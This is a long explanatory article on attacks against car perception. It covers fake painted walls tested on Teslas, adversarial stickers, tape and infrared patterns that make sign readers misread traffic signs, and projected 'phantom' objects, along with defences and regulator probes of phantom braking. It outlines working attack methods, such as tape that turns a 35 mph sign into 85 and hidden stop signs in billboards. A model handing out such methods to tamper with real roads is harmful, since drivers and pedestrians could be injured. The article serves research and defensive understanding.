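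Tesla Oracle's *Tesla FSD v13 passes the ‘painted wall test’ while FSD v12 fails* raises a better objection, which is that Rober turned Autopilot on too late for any version to respond. According to Hawkins, he turned it on a few seconds before the crash. At 40 miles an hour, a car travels 54 metres in three seconds, more than twice its braking distance, so the car probably had room to stop. But it had less time than usual to compare frames for signs that the wall was a flat picture.

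Critics also noticed that Rober engages Autopilot at 39 miles an hour in the published video and at 42 in the uncut footage, so there must have been more than one take. Hawkins dismisses this as normal for YouTube, which it is, but it weakens the video as evidence. The video shows one result per car for each condition, so viewers cannot know whether the Tesla stopped in a take that Rober left out. Hawkins also suspects that someone cut the cartoon-shaped hole in the foam beforehand. That would be showmanship, but it wouldn't have helped fool the car, since any visible cut would have been another sign of a wall.

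Luminar lent Rober the Lexus, and Hawkins reports that the company promoted the video on its website before taking the promotion down. Its shares were up more than 24% on the following Monday, according to Benzinga's *YouTuber Crashes Tesla Into Fake Road Wall, Fooling Vehicle Cameras*. In his notes to the video, Rober thanks the company for the car and says that "no compensation was given", and nobody has produced evidence of a payment.

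The more serious problem with the Lexus comparison is that the two cars differed in more than lidar. In *New 'Wile E. Coyote' Wall Video Puts Tesla's FSD V13 to the Test*, Singh describes the Lexus as running "some sort of basic autonomy or safety software". A program that brakes for anything solid in its path will pass all six trials, but it may also brake for a drifting plastic bag, and no trial checked for needless stops. The Lexus showed that lidar can detect the wall, as expected, but the scores of six out of six for the Lexus and three out of six for the Tesla don't measure how much lidar improves a finished car.

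The most common objection was that Rober had tested the wrong software. Tesla also sells Full Self-Driving, or FSD, a more capable system that a human must still supervise. Brad Templeton (2025), who blogs about self-driving cars, argued that nobody should expect a driver-assistance system like Autopilot to handle such a wall, and that Rober should have tested the current state of the art. Hawkins countered that FSD uses the same cameras. Rober later called the difference between the systems "insignificant", according to Shop4Tesla, a Tesla accessories shop. But identical cameras don't guarantee identical results, because software determines what a car does with the images, so someone had to test a car with FSD against a wall to settle the question.

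### Kyle Paul's repeats

Kyle Paul, a Tesla owner with a much smaller YouTube channel, tested FSD against a fake wall the same month. Dnistran (2025) reports in *Another YouTuber Attempted To Fool Tesla’s FSD With A Fake Wall* that Paul used a closed course and had FSD on in every run. A rental truck held up the printed foam wall from behind. A car that went through the foam would have hit the truck and been wrecked, so Paul kept a foot ready to brake.

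The first car was a 2022 Model Y with Tesla's older Hardware 3 computer and FSD version 12.5.4.2. It approached at around 40 miles an hour, and Paul had to brake hard every time. MotorBiscuit reports that on the second run Paul let the system drive for a while before it reached the wall. The result was the same, which partly answers the complaint that Rober had engaged Autopilot too late.

Because Paul braked, the run doesn't strictly show what the car would have done, but it comes close. If he waited until only full braking could prevent a crash, the car also needed to be braking by then, and it wasn't. He then let the car creep forward, and the wall appeared on its display only when the car was almost touching it.

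Next, Paul tested a friend's 2025 Cybertruck, which had the newer Hardware 4 and FSD 13.2.8. It stopped by itself each time. "At no point did I feel like it was going to hit the wall," Paul said, as quoted in PetaPixel's *YouTuber Tests Whether Tesla Cybertruck is Fooled by Giant Photo* (2025).

Paul later ran the test with two Model Ys, so the comparison was no longer between a car and a pickup. Thompson (2025), in *Man does his own Looney Tunes-style wall experiment with Tesla's autopilot*, reports that a 2024 car with Hardware 4 stopped repeatedly, while a 2022 car with Hardware 3 and a more recent version of its software failed three times. On the third run, Paul did not brake, and the car drove through the wall.

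| Car | Computer | FSD version | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 Model Y | Hardware 3 | 12.5.4.2 | Paul had to brake every time |
| 2025 Cybertruck | Hardware 4 | 13.2.8 | Stopped every time |
| 2022 Model Y | Hardware 3 | 12.6.1 | Failed three times, the last time through the wall |
| 2024 Model Y | Hardware 4 | 13 | Stopped every time |

Rober was right that switching from Autopilot to FSD would not have kept an older car from hitting the wall, but wrong if he meant newer cars too. Jalopnik had mocked the idea that "more software" could make up for the limits of cameras. The newer cars stopped, which is evidence against Jalopnik's view, at least for this wall.

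### What else differed between the cars

The newer cars had new software, a new computer and new cameras, and any of these changes, or all three together, could have made the difference. Singh notes that Hardware 4 cameras have a much higher resolution and that FSD 13 can process their video at full resolution, while FSD 12 on the older cars cannot. Finer detail makes it easier to track small marks on a surface and to spot the texture of a print. To separate the effects of the three changes, someone would have to run the same software on both computers or feed the newer one blurred video.

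The Cybertruck had other possible advantages. It is taller than a Model Y, and a photograph of a road lines up with the real road only from one height. TechEBlog's *Kyle Paul Tesla Cybertruck FSD Mark Rober Fake Wall* suggests that the truck's extra front camera may have helped. The 2024 Model Y later succeeded too, so the Cybertruck's height or shape was probably not essential.

Reports conflict about the light during the Cybertruck runs. PetaPixel says that the daylight was fading, which made the wall stand out more, and that the print was less convincing than Rober's. MotorBiscuit also puts the runs in the evening and says the wall's colours were closer to daylight. TechEBlog describes the light as still bright. If the light had faded, the Cybertruck's task was easier.

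The older car's shadow also provided evidence of the wall. In *Someone Else Tested Whether a Tesla Will Really Crash Into a Wall*, Tangermann quotes Paul remarking during the slow approach that the car was "starting to see its own shadow on the wall". A car's shadow lies flat on an open road but bends upwards where it meets a wall. The car still did not display the wall until it was almost touching it.

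The approach speeds may also have differed. TechEBlog reported that the wall appeared on the Cybertruck's screen from 20 to 30 feet away and that the truck stopped 5 to 10 feet short of it. That leaves at most 25 feet (7.6 metres) for braking. Decelerating at 7 metres per second squared, a vehicle can stop in that distance from about 23 miles an hour, but not from the Model Y's 40. Either the truck was going much more slowly than the Model Y, or it started to brake before the wall appeared on the screen. The second explanation is plausible because a Tesla's display does not necessarily match what the driving network responds to. In that case, the display is also weak evidence of what the older Model Y failed to detect.

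### Whether radar was involved

Radio waves pass easily through foam and reflect strongly from metal, so a car with a working radar could have stopped for the truck behind Paul's wall without detecting the wall.

Radar probably did not detect a truck behind the wall. Hawkins writes that Tesla removed the forward radar from its cars in 2021, so the 2022 Model Y should not have had one. For the newer vehicles, Tesla Oracle reports that a teardown of the Hardware 4 computer revealed a high-definition radar, but that Tesla had not yet started using it for driving. If that was also true of the Cybertruck in the test, its cameras detected the wall. There also cannot have been a truck right behind the wall when the 2022 Model Y drove through it in the later test. If the 2024 car faced the wall in the same position, there was no truck behind the wall when that car stopped.

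Rober never disclosed the first Tesla's model year, as Tesla Oracle points out, so the car might have left the factory with a radar. Even if it did, the foam would have been a very poor radar target.

Carscoops reports another suggestion, made by Rober in an interview, that the older Model Y may have detected the wall in the last few inches with its ultrasonic parking sensors. This is possible only if the car had such sensors, and Hawkins dates their removal to 2021 as well. In any case, a sensor that responds a foot from the wall is too late to stop a car travelling at 40 miles an hour.

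### How much the tests establish

The tests are good evidence that a camera-only car can detect a wall like this but will not always do so, since one stop and one crash are enough to show this. The results of the older and newer cars also differ so consistently that chance is a poor explanation.

Three runs are too few to estimate a failure rate precisely. If a car fails to stop with probability p on each run and the runs are independent, the probability of three stops in a row is (1 − p)³, which is still 5% when p is 0.63. At the usual 95% confidence level, three stops therefore rule out only failure rates above 63%, and three failures rule out only rates below 37%. Paul's runs were not really independent, because if the evening light made the wall recognizable, it did so in every run.

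A failure rate at one wall would not give the risk on the road, which also depends on how often drivers meet such walls, and they practically never do. Passing the test also doesn't show that a car is reliable elsewhere. In February 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that a Cybertruck owner, Jonathan Challinger, blamed FSD for driving the truck into a light post, a far more ordinary obstacle than a photograph of a road.

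The photograph may not have caused the failures. None of Rober's six trials used a blank wall, and the reports of Paul's runs describe only printed ones. Autopilot has hit parked emergency vehicles, and Hawkins adds that it had known difficulty with truck trailers crossing its path, neither of which looks like open road. Rober's Tesla did stop for a stationary mannequin, but engineers train driving software specifically to detect people. If the older Model Y would also have driven into a plain white sheet of foam, its problem was with unfamiliar stationary obstacles in general, and the picture of the road made no difference. A few runs with a blank wall would have settled this. Larry, who writes the newsletter Hagerty's *Never Stop Driving #137*, asked what the right way to test these systems was and answered, "Damned if I know." A good start would be to test with a blank wall as well, at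 the same hour of the day, and record the car's speed.

Tesla has also updated its software since these runs. S&P Global's *Tesla rolls out FSD v14.3 update with MLIR rewrite* covers a 2026 release for Hardware 4 cars. The release also renamed Autopilot "Self-Driving" on the screen. Older cars still matter because many remain on the road, and Tesla Oracle reports that Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, conceded in 2026 that Hardware 3 cannot achieve unsupervised driving. In August 2026, the Chinese channel 小新正在场 again asked whether a disguised wall can fool Tesla's camera-only system in *一面伪装墙能骗过特斯拉纯视觉自动驾驶吗？*, but the text published with the video gives no result.

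### Would a human driver stop?

Rober thinks a person would not hit the wall, and Popular Science quotes the argument that human brains "pick up on the minor visual inconsistencies" in the picture. Singh thinks there is a good chance the same wall would fool some human drivers. Neither offers measurements, and the question remains open.

Paul braked in time whenever he needed to, but he knew about the wall because he had put it there. Viewers of the videos also know about it, and they often see it from the side, where the illusion fails. A fair comparison would need drivers who expect nothing unusual and approach the same wall at the same speed, perhaps in a simulator for safety. If a surprised driver takes a second and a half to react, the car covers 27 metres before the brakes come on and another 23 while it stops, so the driver has to recognize the wall from about 50 metres away.

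## Altered traffic signs

A road painted on a wall misrepresents distance, so a second camera, a few frames of motion or a lidar can expose it. These checks don't expose an altered speed-limit sign, because it is a real, flat sign standing where it appears to stand, and only the number that the software reads has changed. Kühr, Yildirim and colleagues (2026), in *The Spectrum Strikes Back*, point out that cameras are often a car's only source of information about signs, so the other sensors can't be used to check the number.

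### From the camera to the brakes

A sign reader is the software that finds traffic signs in a camera image and identifies them. In some readers, a detector draws a box around anything that looks like a sign, and a classifier then identifies the sign in the box. Others use a single network for both jobs. *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues, 2026) explains that a single network is efficient for a few kinds of sign but performs worse as the number of kinds grows.

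The camera photographs the same sign many times as the car approaches, so the sign reader also needs a rule for turning many readings into one. It might take a vote among recent frames or keep the first clear reading. The result usually appears on the dashboard, and in some cars the driver decides what to do with it. In others, cruise control can adopt the displayed limit, and a more automated car may brake for a stop sign. The danger of a misreading therefore depends on which systems the carmaker has connected to the sign reader.

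### How a pattern survives the drive

Tiny changes to a digital image can make a neural network misclassify it, but such changes rarely work on a road. The sign's distance and angle from the camera keep changing, the light varies, and a printer cannot reproduce every colour. Attackers also cannot alter the scenery behind the sign, so they are limited to changing the sign itself, for example with stickers.

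Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, dealt with this by optimizing one pattern against many views at once. In outline, a computer searches for the pattern that minimizes

average error over many views + penalty for size + penalty for unprintable colours

Here "error" measures how far the classifier is from giving the wrong label the attacker wants. The views included photographs of the sign from various distances and angles and in different light, and copies that the researchers cropped, brightened or distorted by computer. A pattern that works from only one spot has a high average error, so the search moves away from it. The researchers also confined the changes to areas shaped like graffiti, which drivers are used to ignoring.

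*AdvScene* (2026) cautions that averaging over views helps to produce a pattern but is not enough to evaluate it. A real road can always have a combination of light, distance and angle that the sample left out, so testing the pattern still requires driving past the sign.

### Stickers on a stop sign and tape on a speed limit

Eykholt and colleagues put black and white stickers on a real stop sign and photographed it from 15 combinations of distance and angle, between 5 and 40 feet away. A classifier they had trained on American signs labelled it "Speed Limit 45" in every photograph. They then drove towards the sign at up to 20 miles an hour, filming it with a phone, and the classifier gave the same wrong label in 84.8% of the sampled frames. The margin was sometimes small, as in one photograph where the classifier's confidence was 39% for the speed limit and 30% for the stop sign.

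The classifier also had an easier task than a car's sign-recognition system because the researchers cropped every image to the sign by hand. With less careful cropping, it output the attacker's label about 70% of the time.

Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) focused on this weakness in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*. They ran two standard detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on the same photographs and videos, and both detected the altered stop signs about as well as ordinary ones. A detector has to find the sign before classifying it and seldom draws the box around it exactly, so the pattern reaches the classifying step shifted and rescaled. Eykholt's classifiers also worked on images only 32 pixels wide, which probably made them more prone to error.

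The word "currently" in the title proved necessary, because by December 2017 Eykholt's group had adapted its stickers to attack YOLO. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) then reported the first successful physical attack on a commercial car's sign reader.

A much simpler and better-known alteration used a strip of tape. *The score was Tesla 0, electrical tape 1* (Beene, February 2020) reported that researchers at the security company McAfee had put the tape on a sign and tricked a Tesla into speeding. According to McAfee's own account, they tested a 2016 Model S and a 2016 Model X, both with Mobileye camera systems. They began with four computer-designed stickers on a 35 mph sign and kept simplifying until a two-inch strip of black tape that lengthened the middle bar of the 3 was enough to make the dashboard show 85.

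When the driver double-tapped the cruise-control lever in one of these cars, the car adopted the misread limit and began to accelerate. The testers braked well before it reached 85, so the demonstration showed less than some headlines suggested. A 2020 car with Mobileye's newer camera read the sign correctly, although McAfee describes that testing as very limited.

The tape lengthens the middle bar of the 3, which makes it look more like an 8, so it is closer to a forgery than to an optimized pattern like Eykholt's stickers. Even so, according to McAfee, many people who saw the sign did not realize that anyone had altered it.

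### Four commercial cars

A result from one car is weak evidence about another, but for years almost every test used either research models or a single vehicle. Wang, Xie and colleagues ran the first large comparison in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025. They tested four car models from leading brands in the United States. To protect the manufacturers, they published a list of five models, one of which they had not tested.

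The researchers chose hiding attacks, which make a recognition system miss a real sign, and tested them on a stop sign and a 25 mph speed limit sign. The patterns came from Eykholt's method and two later ones, SIB (2019) and FTE (2022). These were the only hiding attacks that had worked in the physical world against a model whose workings the attacker couldn't see, so they had the best chance against a commercial car. The researchers optimized the patterns against the research detectors YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN and hoped they would also work on the cars. They tested outdoors on sunny afternoons and counted an attack as a failure if the car displayed the sign correctly.

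The attacks succeeded much less often overall than earlier papers had reported for research models, but they succeeded every time against certain functions of certain cars. In those cases, the commercial sign reader was more vulnerable than the research models, even though it came from a top brand. The same patterns did not work on other cars or signs. The success that the FTE attack's original paper reported against a commercial sign reader did not generalize either.

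An attacker who can test patterns on the right car might find one that reliably hides a sign, but one who puts up a pattern and waits for passing traffic could not rely on it. The study covers only the display in clear weather, so it doesn't show whether any of the cars would have driven through a junction.

### Spatial memorization

One likely reason for the failures is the way the cars handle a sign after detecting it. Wang and colleagues found that commercial sign readers commonly use a design the researchers call spatial memorization, in which the car stores a detected sign and its location until it has passed that place. In a demonstration, they showed a stop sign for one second, hid it and waited for a minute, and the car still had the sign in memory. This design makes sense for ordinary driving, because a truck can block the view of a stop sign just before the junction, and the car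 still has to stop.

The car's memory of signs makes hiding a sign much harder for an attacker. A pattern that hides a stop sign must work at every moment when the car could store the sign, because a single correct reading defeats it. An appearing attack, which makes the sign reader detect a sign that is not there, needs to work only once.

Wang and colleagues turned this into a new measure of success. Suppose that a sign is readable over the last d metres, the car travels at speed v, and storing a detection takes t seconds. The approach then contains m = d/(v·t) stretches in which the car could store the sign. If the attack succeeds in stretch i with probability pᵢ, and the stretches are independent, then

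hiding succeeds with probability p₁ × p₂ × … × pₘ

appearing succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₘ)

In an invented example, a sign is readable from 30 metres, the car travels at 12 metres a second and the storing time is half a second, which gives five detection moments. If the attack has a 0.5 probability of success at each moment, hiding succeeds about 3% of the time (0.5⁵) and appearing succeeds about 97% of the time (1 − 0.5⁵). The older measure, which averages over the moments, gives 50% for both.

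| Success at each moment | Hiding succeeds on the whole approach | Appearing succeeds on the whole approach |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.001% | 41% |
| 50% | 3% | 97% |
| 90% | 59% | 99.999% |
| 98% | 90% | Almost always |

Driving more slowly increases the number of moments. At 6 metres a second there would be ten, and with a 50% chance of hiding the sign at each moment, the chance of hiding it at all ten would fall to 0.1%.

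Real detection moments are not independent, because the sun, the print and the software stay the same throughout the approach. If all five moments always had the same outcome, hiding attacks and appearing attacks would each succeed 50% of the time. The rates for a real car are probably between that and the figures in the table. The distance at which an attack works also matters. Wang and colleagues describe an attack that always fails in the far half of the approach and always works in the near half. Its average success rate is 50%, but if the car's software memorizes the signs it detects, the attack never hides a sign and always makes one appear.

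The rule for combining frames can matter as much as the pattern on the sign. Eykholt and colleagues expected a car to take a majority vote. In their drive, 84.8% of frames were wrong. If five frames each had that chance of being wrong, independently of the others, the majority would be wrong 97% of the time, so voting would help the attacker. With memorization, one correct frame would be enough to reveal the sign, so it would stay hidden on only 44% of approaches, assuming that the car reads the other frames correctly.

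Memorization therefore gives the car several chances to notice a real stop sign, but no later frame can remove a false one from its memory. To turn a stop sign into a speed limit, an attack must keep the stop sign hidden in every frame and make the car detect the speed limit in at least one.

### Older attacks under the new measure

When Wang and colleagues rescored earlier attacks, the success rate of those designed with full access to the target model fell from about 56% to about 7%. Attacks meant to hide a sign from an unfamiliar model succeeded about 13% of the time. One design feature appeared to add more than 20 percentage points under the old scoring but added about 1 point when measured over a whole approach to the sign. For attacks from the same earlier paper, the old scores could make hiding a sign look easier than making a fake one appear, when it was much harder.

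These figures were calculated by adding memorization to results from research models, so they are not failure rates for cars. Memorization may not explain all of the failures on the road, since some patterns may have had no effect on a commercial reader at any distance.

### Generated pictures and invisible light

If appearing is the easier goal, a good appearing attack should work well on commercial cars, and one did in a later test. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes using an image generator to make pictures that resemble posters or street art but register as traffic signs. The researchers drove two production cars from leading brands past printed pictures, ten times for each arrangement. A passenger saw a false 5 km/h limit or children-crossing warning on the display in 97%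 of the runs. After each run, the researchers moved the car away to clear its memory, so one success could not count twice.

In outdoor tests on research models, the pictures worked in 83.3% of frames overall. The picture that imitated a stop sign worked in only 47.8% of frames at night, but memorization could still make detection nearly certain over a whole approach. The pictures also carried over well between models, fooling eight detectors an average of 82.7% of the time in computer-generated tests. The older SIB attack averaged 17.0% because it rarely worked on detectors other than the one it was made for.

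In a simulator, Ma and colleagues' stop-sign picture caused an unnecessary stop in all ten runs, while older attacks caused none, largely because they worked only at short range. The researchers did not test whether the production cars would brake. The pictures may be more noticeable than claimed. Of 121 people, only 21% took the picture for the real sign, compared with 90% for a genuine one, and only 41% thought such an image was likely to appear in daily life.

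Infrared attacks are harder to notice because people cannot see the light, though many car cameras can detect it. Zimmer and colleagues projected infrared patterns onto real signs and filmed them from a moving car at 10 and 30 km/h. They ran the video through openly available models, and the attack worked in 79.8% to 99.4% of frames, depending on its goal and the car's speed. They did not test any carmaker's system.

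Bright light also weakens the attack. In digital tests by Zimmer and colleagues, attempts to make German speed limits read as the lowest limit succeeded 96% of the time in near-darkness (10 lux) but 5% of the time at 5,000 lux. Ma and colleagues measured about 7,000 lux on a cloudy day, so an infrared pattern of that strength would do little in ordinary daylight. It could still work at dusk, at night or in a car park.

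Kühr and colleagues built a spinning infrared display that an attacker can mount on a sign and switch on remotely. They tested it on two signs with 12 machine-learning models, at distances of up to 20 metres. The attack works only at dawn and night because the camera's exposure must be long enough to capture a full rotation. *The Fluorescent Veil* (2024) uses ink that shows a pattern only under ultraviolet light, so an attacker can also make the pattern appear for a chosen car. These attacks are worrying because an inspector who visits the sign the next day may see nothing wrong with it.

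Other recent work tries to make stickers less noticeable. *The Outline of Deception* (2025) places its patterns along a sign's edge because drivers look at the middle. It tests them on four research networks using photographs of signs. Given Wang and colleagues' results, success on research networks is weak evidence that an attack would work on cars, particularly if it has to hide the real sign.

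### Defences that examine the image

One defence is to train the classifier better. *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) applied a pattern made with Eykholt's method to a real 35 mph sign and photographed it from four distances. Four ordinary classifiers read it correctly in 6 of 16 cases, and hardened versions did so in 12 of 16. The nine-year-old method still works on research classifiers. The farthest photograph was taken from only 4.6 metres, though, and a car that has to slow down for the sign needs to read it from farther away.

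Another approach tries to prove that no sticker of a given size could have changed the classifier's answer. PatchCleanser masks different parts of the image and checks whether the classifier keeps giving the same label. If a mask covers the whole sticker, the answer for that masked image cannot depend on the sticker. On a speed-limit sign, however, the mask may also cover the digits. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) found that the original method could certify only 1.7% to 4.8% of German sign images. Training the classifier on masked signs raised this to between 53.5% and 60.0%.

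An optical filter can block infrared light before it reaches the sensor, but a car's camera uses some of that light at night, and Zimmer and colleagues note that filters make lane markings harder to detect. Checking for readings that keep changing between frames would not help much against their attack, because the wrong reading stayed the same through most of the approach. In one video of 163 frames, it changed only once.

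### Checking a sign against the road

A car can also check whether a speed limit reading is plausible for its location. The Register's *Researchers trick Tesla into massively breaking the speed limit* (2020) observed that a car might be expected to recognize that 85 mph limits are uncommon. This check adds redundancy because tape on a sign does not change a map or the width of the road.

Checking the sign against a map with stored speed limits would have caught the misreading caused by McAfee's tape. Zimmer and colleagues object that map data are often missing or out of date for new roads and construction zones, where a car most needs to read the signs.

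The odds rule from the first section shows how a car could use an imperfect map. Suppose the camera misreads a genuine limit as a particular wrong one once in 10,000 readings, and only one in a million roads mapped at 35 mph has since changed to 85. If the camera reads 85 on a road mapped at 35, a misreading is 100 times as likely as a real change, so the car should ignore the reading. Now suppose the map gives 65, the camera reads 35, and one such road in 100 has a temporary limit of 35 for roadworks. A real 35 sign is then 100 times as likely as a misreading, so the car should slow down. These rates are invented, but the asymmetry is realistic because temporary limits are usually lower than permanent ones.

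A car that is slow to accept higher speed limits but readily accepts lower ones is well protected against McAfee's trick but not against Ma and colleagues' false 5 km/h sign. Zimmer and colleagues expect that a car would probably brake if it read 20 km/h where the map gave 80. On a fast road, sudden braking can cause a rear-end collision. Slowing more gently would reduce the damage. A car that slows at 1 metre per second squared for three seconds loses only 11 km/h and has time to check for cones, workers or a second sign. However, it would enter some genuine roadworks too fast.

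Comparing a sign with the type of road is a cruder check, but it does not need an up-to-date map entry for the sign. The camera can recognize a street with driveways and crossings, where an 85 mph limit would be absurd. The check cannot catch smaller errors, such as confusing 35 with 45 mph, which McAfee's stickers caused in the laboratory. It would also wrongly flag a real 20 mph limit outside a school on an otherwise fast road.

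Checking a sign's placement helps most against appearing attacks. Permanent signs stand beside the road at standard heights and do not move, whereas Ma and colleagues suggest that an attacker could put a picture on a T-shirt or the back of a vehicle. A car could measure a detected sign's height, size and motion, and reject one that moves with the traffic. But a road worker may hold a real stop sign, and temporary speed limit signs often stand on low frames or trailers, so a strict rule would reject some signs that protect people in the road. The check also doesn't help against stickers or tape on a genuine sign, because the sign is already in the right place.

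A car whose map records a stop sign can stop there even if stickers make the sign undetectable. But it will also stop needlessly where the authorities have since removed the sign. If they put the sign up last week, the map may not have it yet. The car then depends on its camera, and perhaps on a general rule to slow down at any junction where it cannot see the crossing traffic.

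## Projected and displayed objects

Stickers and tape work only where there is already a sign to alter. With a projector or a screen, an attacker can make a sign or a pedestrian appear where there was nothing, then switch it off. In *Phantom of the ADAS*, the founding work on the subject, Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (2020) defined a phantom as an object without depth that an advanced driver-assistance system (ADAS) treats as real. They tested a Tesla Model X and the Mobileye 630, a camera unit that displays warnings and speed limits to the driver.

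In one test, researchers projected a human figure onto a closed road and drove a Tesla towards it with the cruise control set to 18 miles an hour. The dashboard showed a pedestrian, and the car braked to 14. Threatpost's *Tesla Autopilot Duped By ‘Phantom’ Images* reports that in another test, projected lane markings led the car towards the oncoming lane. A Mobileye device gave the driver a wrong speed limit after the researchers projected a road sign near it. All of these projections were visible only in the dark.

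The equipment cost a few hundred dollars. The researchers had to stretch a figure projected on the asphalt so that it looked upright from the car, and brighten it to make up for the dull surface, but they didn't have to optimize anything against the car's software. A phantom looks like a pedestrian to people too, so it has a fair chance of working on any detector that recognizes pedestrians by their appearance, whereas optimized patches often fail on networks they were not made for.

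### How briefly a phantom can appear

A driver who sees a glowing figure on the road may realize it is a projection, so the researchers measured how briefly a phantom could appear and still be detected. They projected a stop sign onto a white screen 2 metres in front of the Tesla for one to 24 frames, at 24 frames a second. The Tesla detected every sign that lasted longer than 416 milliseconds, or ten frames. The Mobileye needed only an eighth of a second, according to *Split-Second ‘Phantom’ Images Can Fool Tesla’s Autopilot*, a WIRED article that Ben-Gurion University reposted.

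In *Demo*, Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues hid a stop sign in a McDonald's commercial for half a second, across nine consecutive frames, and played the commercial on a 42-inch television standing in a campus road. The Tesla, running Autopilot, stopped in the middle of the road. (The project's web page gives the sign's duration as 125 milliseconds instead of 500, which is probably a mix-up with the Mobileye's figure.) The researchers also wrote software that finds the part of each frame where viewers are least likely to look.

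A car could ignore anything visible for less than a second, but at 40 miles an hour it would then travel 18 metres before responding to a real child who ran into the road. An attacker could also get around the rule by showing the sign for longer, at a greater risk that someone notices.

### What the makers said, and what later cars do

The researchers wrote to both companies between May and October 2019. By their account, Mobileye answered that there was no flaw and "nothing of interest", because its system had seen an image of a street sign and that was good enough. Mobileye is partly right, because many motorways display their speed limits on electronic panels, and a sign reader that rejected every displayed sign would miss real ones. But accepting a speed limit that appears on a tree is harder to defend.

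Tesla declined to comment because the researchers had switched on an experimental stop-sign feature by changing the car's configuration. The researchers replied that the braking and steering had not depended on that feature, and they left the stop-sign test out of their first paper. After the billboard test in 2020, Tesla wrote to them that Autopilot is for attentive drivers who are ready to take over. Yisroel Mirsky, one of the researchers, objected that people do not use it that way. Even an attentive driver can cancel a needless stop only after it has begun, when the car behind already has to react.

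The billboard test used Tesla's Hardware 3 computer, and the pedestrian test used an older one. Tesla has since released new computers and cameras, rewritten the software and dropped radar, so these results are weak evidence about how a current Tesla would respond to a projected pedestrian. For signs, the closest later evidence is Ma and colleagues' test of printed pictures, which fooled two production cars. Charlie Miller, then a security architect at the driverless-car company Cruise, said the billboard trick would not have worked on lidar, but the researchers didn't test a car with lidar.

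### Why a car brakes for a figure without depth

An object detector learns from images of real pedestrians and signs. A phantom, which is a projected or displayed image of such an object, has the same outline, edges and colours. If the training data contain no projections labelled as fake, training never rewards the detector for telling phantoms from real objects.

That explains the detection, but the Model X braked even though its forward radar and ultrasonic sensors had no solid object to measure. Nassi and colleagues suspect a "better safe than sorry" policy, under which a detection by the camera is enough. Such a policy can be reasonable when the harm from braking unnecessarily is weighed against the harm from hitting a real obstacle.

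Let p be the probability that the obstacle is real, C_miss the cost of failing to brake for a real one, and C_false the cost of a needless stop. Suppose also that braking would prevent the collision. Driving on then has an expected cost of p × C_miss, and braking has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_false. The car should brake when

p × C_miss > (1 − p) × C_false

which, solved for p, gives

p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

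If missing a real obstacle is 1,000 times as bad as stopping needlessly, the threshold for braking is a 1/1,001 probability, or about 0.1%, that the obstacle is real. At that threshold, only about one stop in a thousand is for a real obstacle, but braking is still the right choice.

With a threshold this low, weak visual evidence is enough. The example below applies the odds rule from the first section, again with invented numbers. A pedestrian is in the car's path at one moment in 100,000. The detector is 9,000 times as likely to report a pedestrian when one is there as when none is. The radar misses 30% of pedestrians because a human body reflects radio waves much less strongly than a car does. The radar almost never picks up an echo from an empty road.

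| Evidence so far | Odds of a real pedestrian | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 100,000 | 0.001% |
| Camera detects a pedestrian | 9 to 100 | 8.3% |
| Radar returns no echo | 2.7 to 100 | 2.6% |
| Level at which the car should brake | 1 to 1,000 | 0.1% |

The missing echo makes a pedestrian less likely, but the probability is still 26 times the threshold. Driving on would be justified only if the radar missed fewer than one real pedestrian in 90. Ben Nassi made the same argument without numbers when he told WIRED that "mitigating phantoms comes with a price," because a car that ignores whatever its other sensors fail to confirm will probably have some accidents.

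A car can also slow down without stopping. Slowing from 18 to 14 miles an hour, as the Tesla did, shortens the stopping distance under hard braking from 4.6 metres to 2.8 and gives the cameras more time to capture images. Gentle braking does less harm than a full stop when the alarm is false, so it can be worthwhile at an even lower probability that the object is real.

### Needless braking on the road

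Nobody had reported a phantom attack outside a test when the researchers published their work, but drivers often complain that their cars brake for no apparent reason, a problem known as "phantom braking". In February 2022, the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation into about 416,000 Teslas from the 2021 and 2022 model years. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2022) cites 354 complaints in nine months.

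The investigation ended in June 2026. By then it covered 695,000 cars, and the regulator had 1,182 complaints of its own. After adding Tesla's records and removing duplicates, NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) counted about 25,900 incidents. In a typical complaint, a car traveling at highway speed with no vehicle ahead in its lane slowed by 10 to 20 miles an hour within one to three seconds, until the driver pressed the accelerator.

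Many of the complaints described sunny roads with shadows on them. Shadows are somewhat like natural phantoms, since they are dark shapes with clear edges and no depth, and MonoDepth used them as one of its cues for detecting obstacles. However, shadows cannot explain every case. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2022) reports that in about a third of the complaints the Washington Post analysed, the car slowed down on a two-lane road or highway in situations such as a truck approaching in the distance. In that example, the car detected a real object but wrongly treated it as a danger.

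NHTSA found that some of the behaviour in Tesla's data coincided with the company's switch in mid-2021 from radar and cameras to cameras alone. Removing radar took away one check on what the cameras detected, but it probably isn't the whole explanation, because reported incidents fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026 even though Tesla did not go back to radar. Tesla had released two software updates aimed at the problem in early 2022. Complaints are also a poor measure of how often the problem occurs, since they rose when it was in the news, and some owners may have stopped reporting it.

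A low braking threshold would produce complaints like these, but NHTSA did not establish what caused them. It closed the case because it found no collisions and judged the hazard low. It added that closing the case did not rule out a defect.

The complaints about Honda's automatic emergency braking are more serious. NHTSA received 1,294 about CR-Vs and Accords, of which 31 alleged a crash and 50 alleged an injury. NHTSA's *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* lists 106 complaints about the Honda Insight and Passport, with three crashes and eight people injured. Honda suggested to the regulator that some customers had not understood the system's limits. But in July 2026, American Honda attributed unexpected deceleration in certain Accords and CR-Vs to "software programming issues" and told dealers to install new software (*Product Update*, 2026).

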